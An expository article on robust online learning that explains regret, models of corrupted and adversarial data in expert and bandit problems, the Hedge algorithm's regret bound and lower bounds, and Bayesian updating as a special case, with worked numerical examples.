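# Robust online learning: regret guarantees under adversarial, corrupted and noisy data

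## Regret and the kinds of bad data

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies sequential predictions and decisions. In each round, the learner commits to a prediction, sees the outcome and incurs a loss for its error. Classical statistical learning separates training from testing and assumes that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Online learning combines the two phases and, in its basic form, assumes nothing about the source of the data, which may be a random process, a market or an adversary trying to make the learner fail. Typical applications are click prediction on web pages, network routing and repeated games.

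Robust online learning studies what a learner can still guarantee when the data are bad. Bad data can include measurement noise, a bot's clicks on advertisements, occasional nonsense readings from a sensor, or data points that are all chosen by an opponent. Each kind has its own model, and a guarantee for one does not carry over to another without some work. Two published bounds can also look contradictory only because the papers count the loss differently.

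### The protocol

The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019; new edition 2026) starts from a guessing game. In each round t, an adversary secretly picks a number yₜ between 0 and 1, the player guesses xₜ, the adversary reveals yₜ, and the player incurs a loss of (xₜ − yₜ)². Total loss is a poor measure of skill here. If the numbers came at random from a distribution with variance σ², even a player who knew that distribution could do no better than guess its mean every time, and would still have an expected loss of σ² per round.

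Regret takes out the part that the player could not have avoided. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a fixed reference choice u, the comparator, over the same rounds:

Regret(u) = Σₜ ℓₜ(xₜ) − Σₜ ℓₜ(u), for t = 1, …, T.

Here ℓₜ is the loss function of round t, and T is the number of rounds, called the horizon. The usual comparator is the best fixed choice in hindsight, which in the guessing game is the average of all T numbers. The learner cannot know this choice during play, and the guarantees do not require it to. According to Orabona, the idea of regret goes back to Savage in 1951, who found the word "regret" too emotionally charged, and Hannan extended the idea to repeated games in 1957.

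Much of the theory concerns a learner that is given N predictors or options, called experts, and assigns each a probability. An expert may be a weather forecaster, a fixed action or one setting of a parameter. Every expert then incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner's loss is the average of these losses, weighted by its probabilities. With full information, the learner sees the losses of all N experts after each round. With bandit feedback, it draws one option and sees only that option's loss or reward. The name comes from slot machines, so this literature calls the options "arms". Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, in his foreword to Orabona's book, gives the example of a classifier that must choose among ten labels. With full information it learns the correct label, while with bandit feedback it learns only whether its own guess was right. Other cases fit neither description, such as a spam filter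 whose users report only on the mail that reached their inbox.

What a small regret guarantees depends on how good the comparator is. A problem is realizable if some hypothesis in the learner's class fits the data perfectly or is the true source of the data, and agnostic without this assumption. If a hypothesis fits perfectly, the comparator has zero loss, so regret equals the learner's total loss and a regret bound directly limits its mistakes. In the agnostic case, the best comparator may itself be bad, and low regret guarantees only that the learner is not much worse. The guessing game is agnostic, since no single number fits an arbitrary sequence. Realizable data can still be adversarial. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026), a paper on batch learning, an adversary inserts data points of its choice, but each has the label that the true hypothesis assigns to it.

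The definition also assumes that the comparator faces the same losses as the learner. This comparison is fair only if the losses would have been the same whatever the learner did, which is not true when an opponent reacts to the learner. Some theories of robust choice replace the hindsight comparator with a worst-case value, the reward that an action can secure under the least favourable of several distributions.

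### Two senses of "bounded regret"

In the weaker sense, regret is bounded if it grows more slowly than T, so that average regret per round approaches zero. Orabona calls an algorithm "no-regret" when, for every fixed comparator, the limit of Regret/T is at most zero. The total regret of a "no-regret" algorithm can still grow without limit.

The guessing game has a simple strategy of this kind, called Follow-the-Leader. The player guesses 0.5 in the first round and the average of all previous numbers in each later round. The regret is at most 4 + 4 ln T for every sequence of numbers, even if an adversary sees each guess before picking the number. The proof compares the player with an imaginary one whose average already includes the current number. By a lemma of Hannan's, the imaginary player never does worse in total than the best fixed guess. The real player's average lacks the current number,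 but including it would move the average by at most 2/t in round t, so its absence adds at most 4/t to the player's loss. Summing 4/t over the rounds gives the bound. For a thousand rounds the bound is about 32, or 0.03 per round; for a million it is about 59, or 0.00006 per round. A logarithmic dependence on T is unavoidable in this game.

With experts and arbitrary losses, the optimal regret is higher, of order √(T log N), as Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020) recall in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*. Hedge, which shrinks each expert's weight exponentially in its past losses, attains this order, and a matching lower bound means that no algorithm can improve it.

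In the stronger sense, "bounded" regret stays below a constant that does not depend on T, which requires an assumption about the data. If the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the best expert's mean loss is lower than the second best's by a gap Δ, the optimal expected regret is of order log(N)/Δ. With two experts and a gap of 0.2, ignoring constant factors, this is about 3.5 for any number of rounds, whereas √(T log N) grows from 26 at a thousand rounds to 833 at a million.

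Amir and colleagues showed that corruption of total size C adds only a term of order C to the regret, which is then of order log(N)/Δ + C. They call this bound constant, which is accurate if C stays fixed as T grows. If an adversary can corrupt one per cent of all rounds by a fixed amount, C grows in proportion to T, and the bound no longer implies that average regret goes to zero.

Recent papers prove regret bounds free of T in online inverse linear optimization, where the learner watches an agent whose actions maximise a hidden linear objective and recommends actions of its own. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (February 2026) proved such bounds for action sets with a particular discrete structure, measuring corruption by the number of rounds in which the agent acted suboptimally. It left open whether a bound free of T also holds when corruption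 is measured by the total suboptimality of the agent's actions, where the known bound still had a log T factor. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with $O(d)$ Regret* (September 2026) proved a regret bound of order d + C for every T, where d is the dimension and C is the total amount by which the agent's actions fell short of the learner's recommendations under the agent's objective. Each shortfall is at most the suboptimality of the agent's action, so this result appears to close that gap.

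### Noise, tampering and full control

Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, write the observed reward as the sum of a true reward, a noise term and a corruption term. The noise has mean zero given everything that happened before. The corruption need not, and only its total size is limited. Over T rounds, independent noise of size 1 adds up to order √T because the signs mostly cancel, while corruption of size 1 that always has the same sign adds up to T. A learner can average out noise, and the standard rates already allow for it, so noise does not count toward the corruption limit.

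At the opposite extreme, an adversary chooses all the data. Orabona observes that this rules out any strategy based on a statistical model of the data, because the adversary can change its behaviour as soon as the learner acts on an estimate. Regret is simple to define here, though, because there is no separate, undisturbed version of the data and so only one set of losses on which to compute it.

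Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced a bandit model between the purely random and fully adversarial cases. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution, but an adversary sees each round's random rewards and may alter them before the learner gets its feedback. They had click fraud in mind, for instance a bot that repeatedly triggers a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it, so that the advertisement looks unpopular. Learners designed for purely random data base most decisions on a few early observations, so an adversary who corrupts on the order of log T opening rounds can make them permanently discard the best arm. Learners designed for fully adversarial data avoid this failure, but their regret is of order √T even when nearly all the data are uncorrupted and log T would have been achievable. Lykouris and colleagues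 therefore wanted guarantees that match the random case when there is no corruption and worsen gradually as corruption increases.

The two kinds of adversary can also appear together. In Di and Gu's setting, one adversary chooses all the true rewards and another falsifies what the learner observes. The falsification adds difficulty even when the true rewards are already adversarial, because it can depend on the action the learner has just drawn, and because Di and Gu compute regret on the true rewards, which the falsification does not change.

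### Measuring the corruption

The most common measure is the corruption level C. In each round take the largest change that the adversary makes to any option's loss, and add these up:

C = Σₜ maxᵢ |loss of i after corruption − loss of i before corruption|.

Lykouris and colleagues use this sum, as do Amir and colleagues, and Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. The main algorithm in each of these three papers does not need to know C. Lykouris and colleagues call such an algorithm "agnostic" to the corruption, a use of the word unrelated to agnostic learning.

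One can instead count the bad rounds and ignore the size of the corruption. *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021) allows k outlier rounds with arbitrary data of any size. If all losses, including corrupted ones, lie between 0 and 1, C is at most k. It can be far smaller. For example, a change of 0.001 in each of 1,000 rounds gives C = 1 and k = 1,000. If outliers have no size limit, a single round can make C arbitrarily large, so only the count remains useful.

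The letter an author uses doesn't reliably show which measure they mean. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), on bandit problems in which the learner sees some context before it acts, uses C for a number of rounds, and Gupta and colleagues switch to a count for part of their discussion. Others measure corruption by the change in expected values. In *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025), the adversary changes an arm's expected reward, whereas in older papers it changes the reward actually drawn. Random changes that cancel on average add nothing to C when it is measured by expected values, so an adversary can be stronger under that measure with the same nominal C.

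In Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model, from robust statistics, each observation comes from the distribution of interest, P, with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution, Q, with probability ε. The learner never finds out which. On average, εT of the T observations are outliers, so the number of outliers, k, grows in proportion to the horizon. A regret bound with an additive term in k therefore does not by itself guarantee that average regret vanishes.

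### Oblivious and targeted corruption

Under bandit feedback the learner draws its action at random, and it matters whether the adversary acts before or after the draw. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) calls an adversary oblivious if it knows the round's losses and the learner's probabilities but not the action drawn, and targeted if it also knows the action. Di and Gu call these adversaries weak and strong.

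An "oblivious" adversary can know more than the term suggests. In Gupta and colleagues' model, the corruption may depend on everything the learner did in earlier rounds and on the random rewards of the current one. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) likewise lets the adversary know the learner's policy and the full history. Only the random draw that determines the learner's current choice stays hidden. If the learner chooses deterministically, the adversary can infer the choice from the learner's probabilities, and Lykouris and colleagues criticize several earlier algorithms for this weakness.

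That one draw matters because of how bandit learners estimate losses. An action that the learner plays with probability 0.01 yields data in about one round in a hundred, so a common estimator multiplies each observed loss by 100 to make up for the rounds without data. An attacker who must commit before the draw gains nothing from the multiplier on average, because it applies only one time in a hundred. A targeted attacker can wait for the rare draw and use its corruption budget there, so every unit of corruption moves the estimate by 100.

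The measure of corruption also depends on the kind of attacker. An oblivious attacker has to specify changes for all options, and the largest change counts toward its budget for the round, whether or not the learner drew that option. For a targeted attacker, only the change to the observation the learner receives counts. Di and Gu therefore use two separate budgets, and for the same interference the oblivious budget is always at least as large. Bounds stated in terms of different budgets are not directly comparable.

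The word "oblivious" has other uses. In game-theoretic writing, an oblivious adversary is often one who fixes the whole sequence before play begins. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* uses the term for an adversary who prepares the extra data points without having seen the clean sample.

### Which losses to count

When a round has both a true loss and an altered one, the definition of regret must specify which to count. Clean regret uses the losses before corruption, while corrupted-loss regret uses the losses after it. Inlier regret sums only over rounds that are not outliers. Van Erven and colleagues study it for general convex losses and call it robust regret.

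Ito gives a sensible test for choosing between clean and corrupted-loss regret. If only the learner's observations were corrupted, it suffered the true losses, so clean regret is appropriate. If the experts' own predictions were corrupted, the altered losses are real, so corrupted-loss regret is appropriate. Lykouris and colleagues' examples of corruption in a restaurant recommendation service include one of each. A competitor's fake review changes the feedback the service receives but not the quality of the meals. Building work next door makes the restaurant less pleasant for a while, so guests sent there do have a worse evening.

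Inlier regret is suitable when predicting the corrupted data well doesn't matter. Gupta and colleagues argue that with click fraud and fake reviews, the rewards in the corrupted rounds are of no interest and the aim is to perform well on the rest. Inlier regret is also the natural choice when outliers can be arbitrarily large, since one extreme reading from a broken sensor could otherwise outweigh a thousand ordinary rounds.

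A small example shows how much the three figures can differ. Over 1,000 rounds, expert A loses 0.3 per round and expert B loses 0.5. In 40 of those rounds, an adversary changes A's loss to 1 and B's to 0. The learner follows B in 100 rounds, including those 40, and A in the other 900. A is the best fixed expert both before the corruption and after it, when A's total loss is 328 and B's is 480. The regret against A builds up as follows.

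| Rounds | Clean regret | Corrupted-loss regret | Inlier regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 unchanged, learner follows A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 unchanged, learner follows B | 60 × 0.2 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 40 changed, learner follows B | 40 × 0.2 = 8 | 40 × (0 − 1) = −40 | not counted |
| Total | 20 | −28 | 12 |

The same choices look mediocre or very good depending on how regret is measured. If the 40 changes were errors in the log that the learner reads, its true loss was 320 and A's would have been 300, so the right figure is 20. If A really did fail 40 times while B was perfect, the learner lost 300 against A's 328 and was right to follow B in those rounds. If the 40 rounds came from a bot, the right figure is 12.

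The corruption level is 40 × 0.7 = 28, because it counts the larger change in each corrupted round, and A's loss moved by 0.7 while B's moved by only 0.5. It matches the −28 in size only by coincidence. The outlier count is 40, or four per cent of the rounds. Under bandit feedback, a targeted attacker could have shown the learner the same falsified losses with a corruption level of only 40 × 0.5 = 20, by changing only B's loss, which is the only one the learner sees in those rounds.

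Clean regret and corrupted-loss regret differ by at most 2C. Let cₜ be the largest change to any expert's loss in round t. The learner's loss is an average of the experts' losses, so the corruption changes it by at most cₜ. The comparator's loss also changes by at most cₜ, so the difference between the two losses changes by at most 2cₜ. Summing over the rounds gives 2C. This bound holds for every comparator, so it holds for the best one, even if the corruption changes which expert is best. In the example, the difference between the two regrets is 48 and the limit is 56. The difference would have reached 56 if B's loss had also moved by 0.7. A similar bound holds for inlier regret when losses lie between 0 and 1. Each omitted round then contributes between −1 and 1 to the clean regret against a given comparator, so inlier regret and clean regret differ by at most k.

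The negative entry in the table explains why the following two results are consistent. Gupta and colleagues show that no learner can keep clean or inlier regret below the order of C in general. Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm for adversarial data, has corrupted-loss regret of order √T at any level of corruption, even when C is much larger than √T. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the learner does not know which is which. In each of the first 2C rounds, an adversary swaps the two rewards with probability one half. The feedback in these rounds contains no information about which arm is better, so any learner picks the worse arm half the time, on average over the two possible orders of the arms. In the roughly C unswapped rounds, the learner therefore loses about C/2 relative to the better arm. In the roughly C swapped rounds, the worse arm gives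 the reward of 1, so the learner gains about C/2 relative to the better arm. The loss and gain cancel on the corrupted rewards, but the learner is behind by about C on the clean rewards.

Published bounds differ in which of these conventions they use. Lykouris and colleagues compute regret on the rewards after corruption. Gupta and colleagues and Amir and colleagues compute it on the losses or rewards before corruption, using their means instead of the random values. This variant, called pseudo-regret, removes luck from the comparison. Ito uses the losses after corruption. The 2C rule converts between the conventions, but the conversion sometimes loses the main improvement in a result. A corrupted-loss bound that grows more slowly than C, as Ito's does, becomes a clean bound of order C, and converting back does not recover the sharper bound.

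## Hedge and Bayes' rule as one update

### Why following the leader fails

Follow-the-Leader works in the guessing game because its guess hardly moves after the first few rounds. With a finite list of experts, the learner follows one expert until another overtakes it, then switches completely. An adversary can time the losses to punish every switch.

*Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with only two experts, A and B. Their losses are (0.5, 0) in the first round, then (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and so on. B leads by 0.5 after round 1, so a learner that follows the leader picks B and loses 1. A then leads by 0.5, so the learner switches to A, which loses 1 in the next round. The learner loses 1 in every round after the first, or nearly T over T rounds, while each expert loses about T/2. The regret is therefore about T/2,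 and the average regret per round stays at about 1/2.

Better tie-breaking would not help, because any rule that picks one expert without randomness has this weakness. An adversary who knows the rule can compute each choice in advance, give that expert a loss of 1 and give the other a loss of 0. After T rounds the learner has lost T, and the two experts have lost T between them, so the better one has lost at most T/2. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example of the same failure in classification, where the learner always uses whichever of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" fits the past better.

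The strategy works very well on milder data. De Rooij and colleagues bound its regret by the number of times the leader changes. When the losses are independent draws with a gap between the best expert and the rest, the leader almost surely changes only finitely often. The learner needs a rule that still favours the leader but shifts its weight in small steps.

### Hedge and its regret bound

Hedge is such a rule. Let Lᵢ(t) be the total loss of expert i after t rounds. In round t, the learner follows expert i with probability

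pᵢ(t) = exp(−η Lᵢ(t−1)) / Σⱼ exp(−η Lⱼ(t−1)).

Each unit of loss multiplies an expert's weight by exp(−η), where η is the learning rate. If η is very large, nearly all the weight is on the expert with the lowest total loss so far, and Hedge becomes Follow-the-Leader. If η is close to zero, the weights stay nearly equal whatever the losses are.

On the losses above, experts A and B take turns leading by 0.5, so Hedge puts a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−η/2)) on the expert about to incur a loss of 1. With T = 10,000 and η = 0.024, this probability is about 0.503. Hedge's final regret is about 30, compared with about 5,000 for Follow-the-Leader.

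The general proof tracks the total weight W(t) = Σᵢ exp(−η Lᵢ(t)), which starts at W(0) = N. It squeezes the final total between two limits. The lower limit is the weight of the best expert alone. If L* is that expert's total loss, then

W(T) ≥ exp(−η L*).

For the upper limit, look at how much weight disappears in one round. Each expert's weight shrinks by the factor exp(−η × its loss), so W(t)/W(t−1) is the average of these factors under the learner's own probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, bounds such an average for any quantity between 0 and 1: the mean of exp(−ηX) is at most exp(−η × mean of X + η²/8). Here the mean of X is the learner's loss h(t), which gives

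W(t) ≤ W(t−1) × exp(−η h(t) + η²/8).

Multiplying over all T rounds, with H for the learner's total loss, gives W(T) ≤ N exp(−ηH + η²T/8). Put the two limits together, take logarithms and divide by η:

H − L* ≤ ln N/η + ηT/8.

When the learner loses heavily, the total weight falls, but it cannot fall below the best expert's weight. The first term in the resulting regret bound is the regret from starting with equal weights and moving away from them slowly. The second is the regret from reacting to losses that turn out to be uninformative, which accounts for all of Hedge's regret in the two-expert example.

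Setting η = √(8 ln N/T) makes the two terms equal and minimises their sum, which gives a bound of √(T ln N/2). With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and the regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. A million experts would raise the bound only to 263. Textbooks often give a bound twice as large, √(2T ln N). For example, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves that version first and leaves the sharper analysis as an exercise.

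The proof does not depend on where the losses came from, so it also applies to corrupted losses. In the example, the regret on the corrupted losses is therefore at most 107 at any corruption level C, and by the 2C rule the regret on the clean losses is at most 107 + 2C. On random losses with a gap, Hedge with this fixed learning rate still has regret of order √T, because its weights move away from equality so slowly. Versions whose learning rate starts high and falls over time can do much better on such losses.

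The second step of the proof introduces −(1/η) ln[W(t)/W(t−1)], which De Rooij and colleagues call the mix loss of round t. The mix losses add up to at most L* + (ln N)/η, and the term added to L* does not depend on T. All the growth of the regret bound with T comes from the mixability gap, the difference between the learner's loss and the mix loss, which Hoeffding's lemma limits to η/8 per round.

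### Coin flips and the lower bound

No learner can improve on √(T ln N/2) when N and T are both large, and the argument needs no cunning adversary. Let every expert's loss in every round be 0 or 1 by an independent fair coin flip. The past then carries no information about the next round, so every learner has an expected loss of T/2. The best expert in hindsight does better by luck. An expert's total loss has standard deviation √T/2, and for large N the luckiest of N experts ends about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the mean. The expected regret is therefore about

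√(2 ln N) × √T/2 = √(T ln N/2).

Since this is an average over coin-flip sequences, at least one particular sequence must cost the learner that much.

*Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning* (Orabona and Pal, 2015) replaces the approximate lower bound with an explicit inequality for finite N and T that has the same leading constant. This bound is weak for small N and stays negative until N reaches the tens of thousands, so a direct calculation is more useful for 10 experts. The luckiest of the ten has a total loss that averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, which over 10,000 rounds gives a regret of 77. The optimal worst-case regret therefore lies between 77 and Hedge's bound of 107.

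An adversary can cause more regret than it would with independent coin flips. With two experts, it can flip one coin per round to decide which one takes a loss of 1. At T = 10,000 this raises the expected regret from 28 to 40, against a Hedge bound of 59. In one generalisation, called COMB, the adversary ranks the experts by their current standing and flips a coin to decide whether to advance those of odd rank or those of even rank. Gravin, Peres and Sivan proved this strategy optimal for three experts in a game that ends at a random time, and conjectured that it is asymptotically optimal for any number of experts.

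*On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) completes the refutation of that conjecture. COMB is optimal for up to four experts. With five, the best split by rank sets the first and third against the other three. With six or more, no fixed split by rank is optimal, and the adversary's best move must also depend on how far apart the experts are. For games that end at a random time, the paper also lowers the best known upper bound on the optimal regret by a factor of √π/2, about 0.89, which makes it exact in the limit of many experts. The factor comes from the random length T, since the average of √T is √π/2 times the square root of the average T. For a fixed horizon, √(T ln N/2) remains the right leading term.

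### What the bound assumes

Hoeffding's lemma requires losses in a known range. If they lie in an interval of width σ instead of 1, the learner divides η by σ, and the bound is multiplied by σ. This requires knowing σ. AdaHedge, a variant from de Rooij and colleagues, uses the observed mixability gap instead of a worst-case bound on it. In each round it sets η to ln N divided by the accumulated gap, so it starts as Follow-the-Leader and lowers η only as the gap grows. It needs neither the range nor the horizon, and the leading term of its regret bound is at most σ√(T ln N).

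Some losses have no useful range at all. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, assume only that the (1+ε)-th moment of each loss is at most θ, for some ε between 0 and 1. The optimal rate is then of order

(θT)^(1/(1+ε)) × (ln N)^(ε/(1+ε)).

When ε = 1, the losses have a bounded second moment and the regret bound is the usual √(θT ln N). When ε = 0.5, the bound grows with the horizon as T^(2/3). For 10 experts, 10,000 rounds and θ = 1, lowering ε from 1 to 0.5 raises the bound from about 150 to about 610, ignoring constants. Earlier algorithms were designed for ε = 1, and their regret could include an additional power of N when ε was smaller. Shibukawa and Ito's algorithm attains the optimal rate without needing ε or θ as inputs.

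The bound also treats the learner's loss as the weighted average of the experts' losses. This average is the learner's expected loss if it draws one expert at random according to the weights. The adversary may know the probabilities but must fix the losses before the draw. With probability 99 per cent, the realised total loss exceeds the expected total by no more than about 152 over 10,000 rounds, by a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sequences. The learner can instead average the experts' predictions and submit the result. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the loss of the average is at most the average of the losses, so the same bound holds without randomness. When the choices form a continuous convex set, with no list of experts to weight, the usual tool is gradient descent.

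The tuned learning rate contains T, which the learner may not know. The simplest remedy is the doubling trick, in which the learner plays as if the horizon were 1, then restarts with a horizon of 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. The bounds for the separate blocks add up to at most 3.4 times the bound for a known horizon, or about 366 in the running example, and each restart discards everything learned so far. Lowering η over time avoids the restarts. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) gives a bound of √(T ln N) with η = 2√(ln N/t) in round t, valid for every T simultaneously. In the example this is 152, which is √2 times the bound for a known horizon.

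### Bayes' rule as a special case

Suppose now that each expert is a hypothesis that assigns a probability to every possible next outcome, given the past. The natural loss is the logarithmic one, −ln of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurs. A forecast of 0.9 for something that happens costs 0.11, and a forecast of 0.01 costs 4.6. Set η = 1. Hedge's weight for hypothesis i is then

exp(−total log loss of i) = the product of the probabilities that i assigned to the observed outcomes.

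This product is the likelihood of i. If the initial weights are prior probabilities πᵢ instead of being equal, each weight is the prior times the likelihood. Dividing by the total gives the Bayesian posterior, so Hedge's multiplicative update is Bayes' rule.

The learner's forecast is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts under the posterior, called the Bayesian mixture. Let Pᵢ be the probability that hypothesis i assigns to the whole observed sequence and Q the probability that the mixture assigns to it. By the chain rule of probability, Q is the sum of all πᵢPᵢ, and the total log loss of any forecaster is −ln of the probability it gives the whole sequence. A sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every hypothesis j

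Q ≥ πⱼPⱼ, and therefore −ln Q ≤ −ln Pⱼ + ln(1/πⱼ).

The mixture's regret to hypothesis j is at most the log of one over j's prior weight, for every sequence and every horizon. The bound doesn't require any hypothesis to be true or the data to be random, so it holds even if an adversary chooses every outcome after seeing the forecast.

With N equally weighted hypotheses, the regret bound is ln N. For ten hypotheses this is 2.3, however many rounds are played, while Hedge's bound for general losses is 107 at 10,000 rounds. The difference is due entirely to the mixability gap. Under log loss with η = 1, the ratio W(t)/W(t−1) is the probability that the mixture assigned to the outcome, so the learner's loss equals the mix loss and the gap is zero. This depends on the learner forecasting with the mixture. If it instead draws one hypothesis from the posterior and uses that hypothesis's forecast,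 its expected loss is the posterior-weighted average of the hypotheses' log losses, which is never smaller than the mix loss and can be infinite.

The ln N bound cannot be improved for general classes. Suppose each of N hypotheses is certain of a different sequence. The probabilities a forecaster assigns to these sequences sum to at most 1, so at least one sequence gets probability 1/N or less. On that sequence, the forecaster's regret is at least ln N.

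### Continuous parameters

A model with continuous parameters, such as linear regression with d coefficients, has infinitely many hypotheses, each with prior probability zero. The bound ln(1/π) is then infinite. The solution is to compare the mixture with a small cloud of parameters around the target θ instead of with θ alone. For any distribution R over the parameters,

mixture's loss ≤ average loss under R + KL(R, prior),

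where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far R departs from the prior. The inequality again holds on every sequence. A narrow cloud predicts almost as well as θ itself but has a large divergence from the prior, and a wide cloud has the opposite fault.

Kakade and Ng, in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*, worked out this trade-off in 2004 for linear and logistic regression. Their prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance ν² in each coordinate. They require that each input vector has length at most 1 and that the loss has a second derivative of at most c, which is one over the noise variance in linear regression. The best cloud has a variance that shrinks roughly as 1/T, and the regret to any θ is at most

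‖θ‖²/(2ν²) + (d/2) ln(1 + Tcν²/d).

The first term grows with the target's distance from the centre of the prior. The second grows like (d/2) ln T because, after T rounds, the data can distinguish values of each coefficient that are about 1/√T apart. In a grid that fine, the cell containing the target has prior probability of about T^(−d/2), and the negative log of that probability is (d/2) ln T. With d = 10 and c = ν = 1, the second term is 35 after 10,000 rounds and 58 after a million.

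For Gaussian linear regression, Kakade and Ng also proved a matching lower bound, again from the fact that probabilities sum to one. In the simplest case, with one coefficient and every input equal to 1, the Bayesian mixture's loss exceeds the best penalised loss of a fixed parameter by exactly ½ ln(1 + T) on every sequence. Any other forecaster must assign some sequence a lower probability than the mixture does, and so has a higher loss on that sequence. Later work could therefore improve the result only by changing the setting. *Worst-Case Bounds for Gaussian Process Models* (Kakade, Seeger and Foster, 2005) extended the guarantee to priors on functions, where the number of parameters is infinite. *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) modified the mixture to give new upper and lower bounds for large classes of experts.

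### Mixable losses

Log loss has no mixability gap, and the learner can avoid one for some other losses. A loss is mixable at rate η if, for any weights on the experts and any predictions they make, there is a single prediction whose loss is at most the mix loss for every outcome. Vovk's aggregating algorithm keeps Hedge's weights and submits such a prediction in every round. Since the mix losses add up to at most L* + ln N/η, the regret is at most ln N/η for every T, a bound restated in *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (2014). The loss determines η, so the learner does not need to tune it or know the horizon.

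Squared error is mixable. For predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1, the rate is 2, and the regret with ten experts is at most 1.15. Absolute error is not mixable. To see why, suppose that two experts with equal weight predict 0 and 1.

| Loss | Best single prediction | Its loss, whichever outcome occurs | Mix loss at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.283 |
| Absolute error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.283 |

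Under squared error, the compromise has a loss of 0.25, which is below the mix loss. This is because squared error is curved, which makes the loss of the compromise smaller than the average of the two experts' losses. Absolute error is linear between the two predictions, so the compromise has the same loss as that average, 0.5. The mix loss is below 0.5 at every positive η, so absolute error is not mixable. The zero-one loss of classification, which counts mistakes, is not mixable either.

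Vovk also proved a converse. According to *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014), regret against finitely many experts can stay below a constant only if the loss is mixable. With adversarial data, constant regret is possible for log loss and squared error, while regret grows on the order of √T for losses such as absolute error. The guessing game also uses squared error, but it has ln T regret because its comparators are all the numbers between 0 and 1 rather than a finite list.

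### A prior on the adversary's moves

The Bayesian mixture places its prior on the experts, whereas *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning* (Terenin and Negrea, 2025) places it on what the adversary will do next. Its learner uses Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one. In each round, the learner simulates the rewards of all remaining rounds from its prior, adds them to the rewards each expert has already earned, and follows the expert with the highest total. Early on, the simulated rewards often overturn a narrow lead, so the learner spreads its choices. Near the end, few rounds remain to simulate, so it mostly follows the current leader.

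The idea came from the work of Gravin, Peres and Sivan, who found that the learner's optimal strategy in the three-expert game has this form. Terenin and Negrea's contribution is an analysis for general priors. They split the regret against any adversary into two parts:

regret = prior regret + excess regret.

Prior regret is the regret the learner would expect if the adversary drew its moves from the prior. Excess regret is the additional regret from the prior being wrong, and it can be negative if the adversary is weaker than the simulated one.

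The real adversary follows no distribution, so Terenin and Negrea take the learner's prior from the lower bound. If the simulated adversary flips fair coins, every expert has the same expected reward in every round, so all learners have the same expected regret against it. The prior regret is therefore also a lower bound on the regret any learner can guarantee, and it is of order √(T log N). If the excess regret is never of higher order, the learner is optimal up to a constant factor. Terenin and Negrea prove this bound on the excess for a Gaussian version of the coin flips. A round with s rounds left, including itself, adds excess regret of order at most √(log N/s), and these amounts also sum to order √(T log N).

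For a finite list of experts, this method matches Hedge's rate. Its advantage appears when there are infinitely many experts. For experts indexed by the points between 0 and 1, and rewards that are at most β in size and change by at most λ per unit of distance, Terenin and Negrea obtain a regret of order β√(T log(1+λ)). They expect this rate to be optimal but do not prove a matching lower bound. The learner can run the method with existing software for Bayesian optimization, whereas the usual extension of Hedge needs samples from a distribution that is often intractable. As analysed, the method needs to know the horizon because it simulates the game to its end.

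### How far "Bayes is robust" holds

The log-loss bound shows that Bayesian updating is robust in the sense that, on any data, the mixture predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis in its class. The proof does not support broader claims of robustness.

Suppose a learner gives equal prior probability to two hypotheses about a coin: that heads has probability 0.3, and that it has probability 0.7. In 1,000 tosses, heads comes up 550 times, spread evenly. Each head favours the second hypothesis by a factor of 7/3 and each tail favours the first by the same factor, so the final odds are (7/3)^100, or more than 10^36 to 1, in favour of 0.7. The posterior therefore puts almost all its weight on a wrong hypothesis. The regret bound still holds, because the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the 0.7 hypothesis by at most ln 2, about 0.69. Always forecasting 0.55 would have reduced the total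 loss by about 50, but that forecast was not in the class.

Now the learner acts on its forecasts. In every round it can buy a ticket for 0.65 that pays 1 if the coin lands heads, and it buys whenever the mixture puts the probability of heads above 0.65. After a few dozen tosses it buys every time and loses 0.10 per ticket on average, nearly 100 in all. A learner acting on the other hypothesis, which the posterior has practically ruled out, would never have bought a ticket and so would have lost nothing. Regret in money therefore grows in proportion to T, while regret in log loss stays below 0.69. If Hedge is instead applied directly to the monetary losses, with "always buy" and "never buy" as its experts, its regret is at most 19 over the same rounds.

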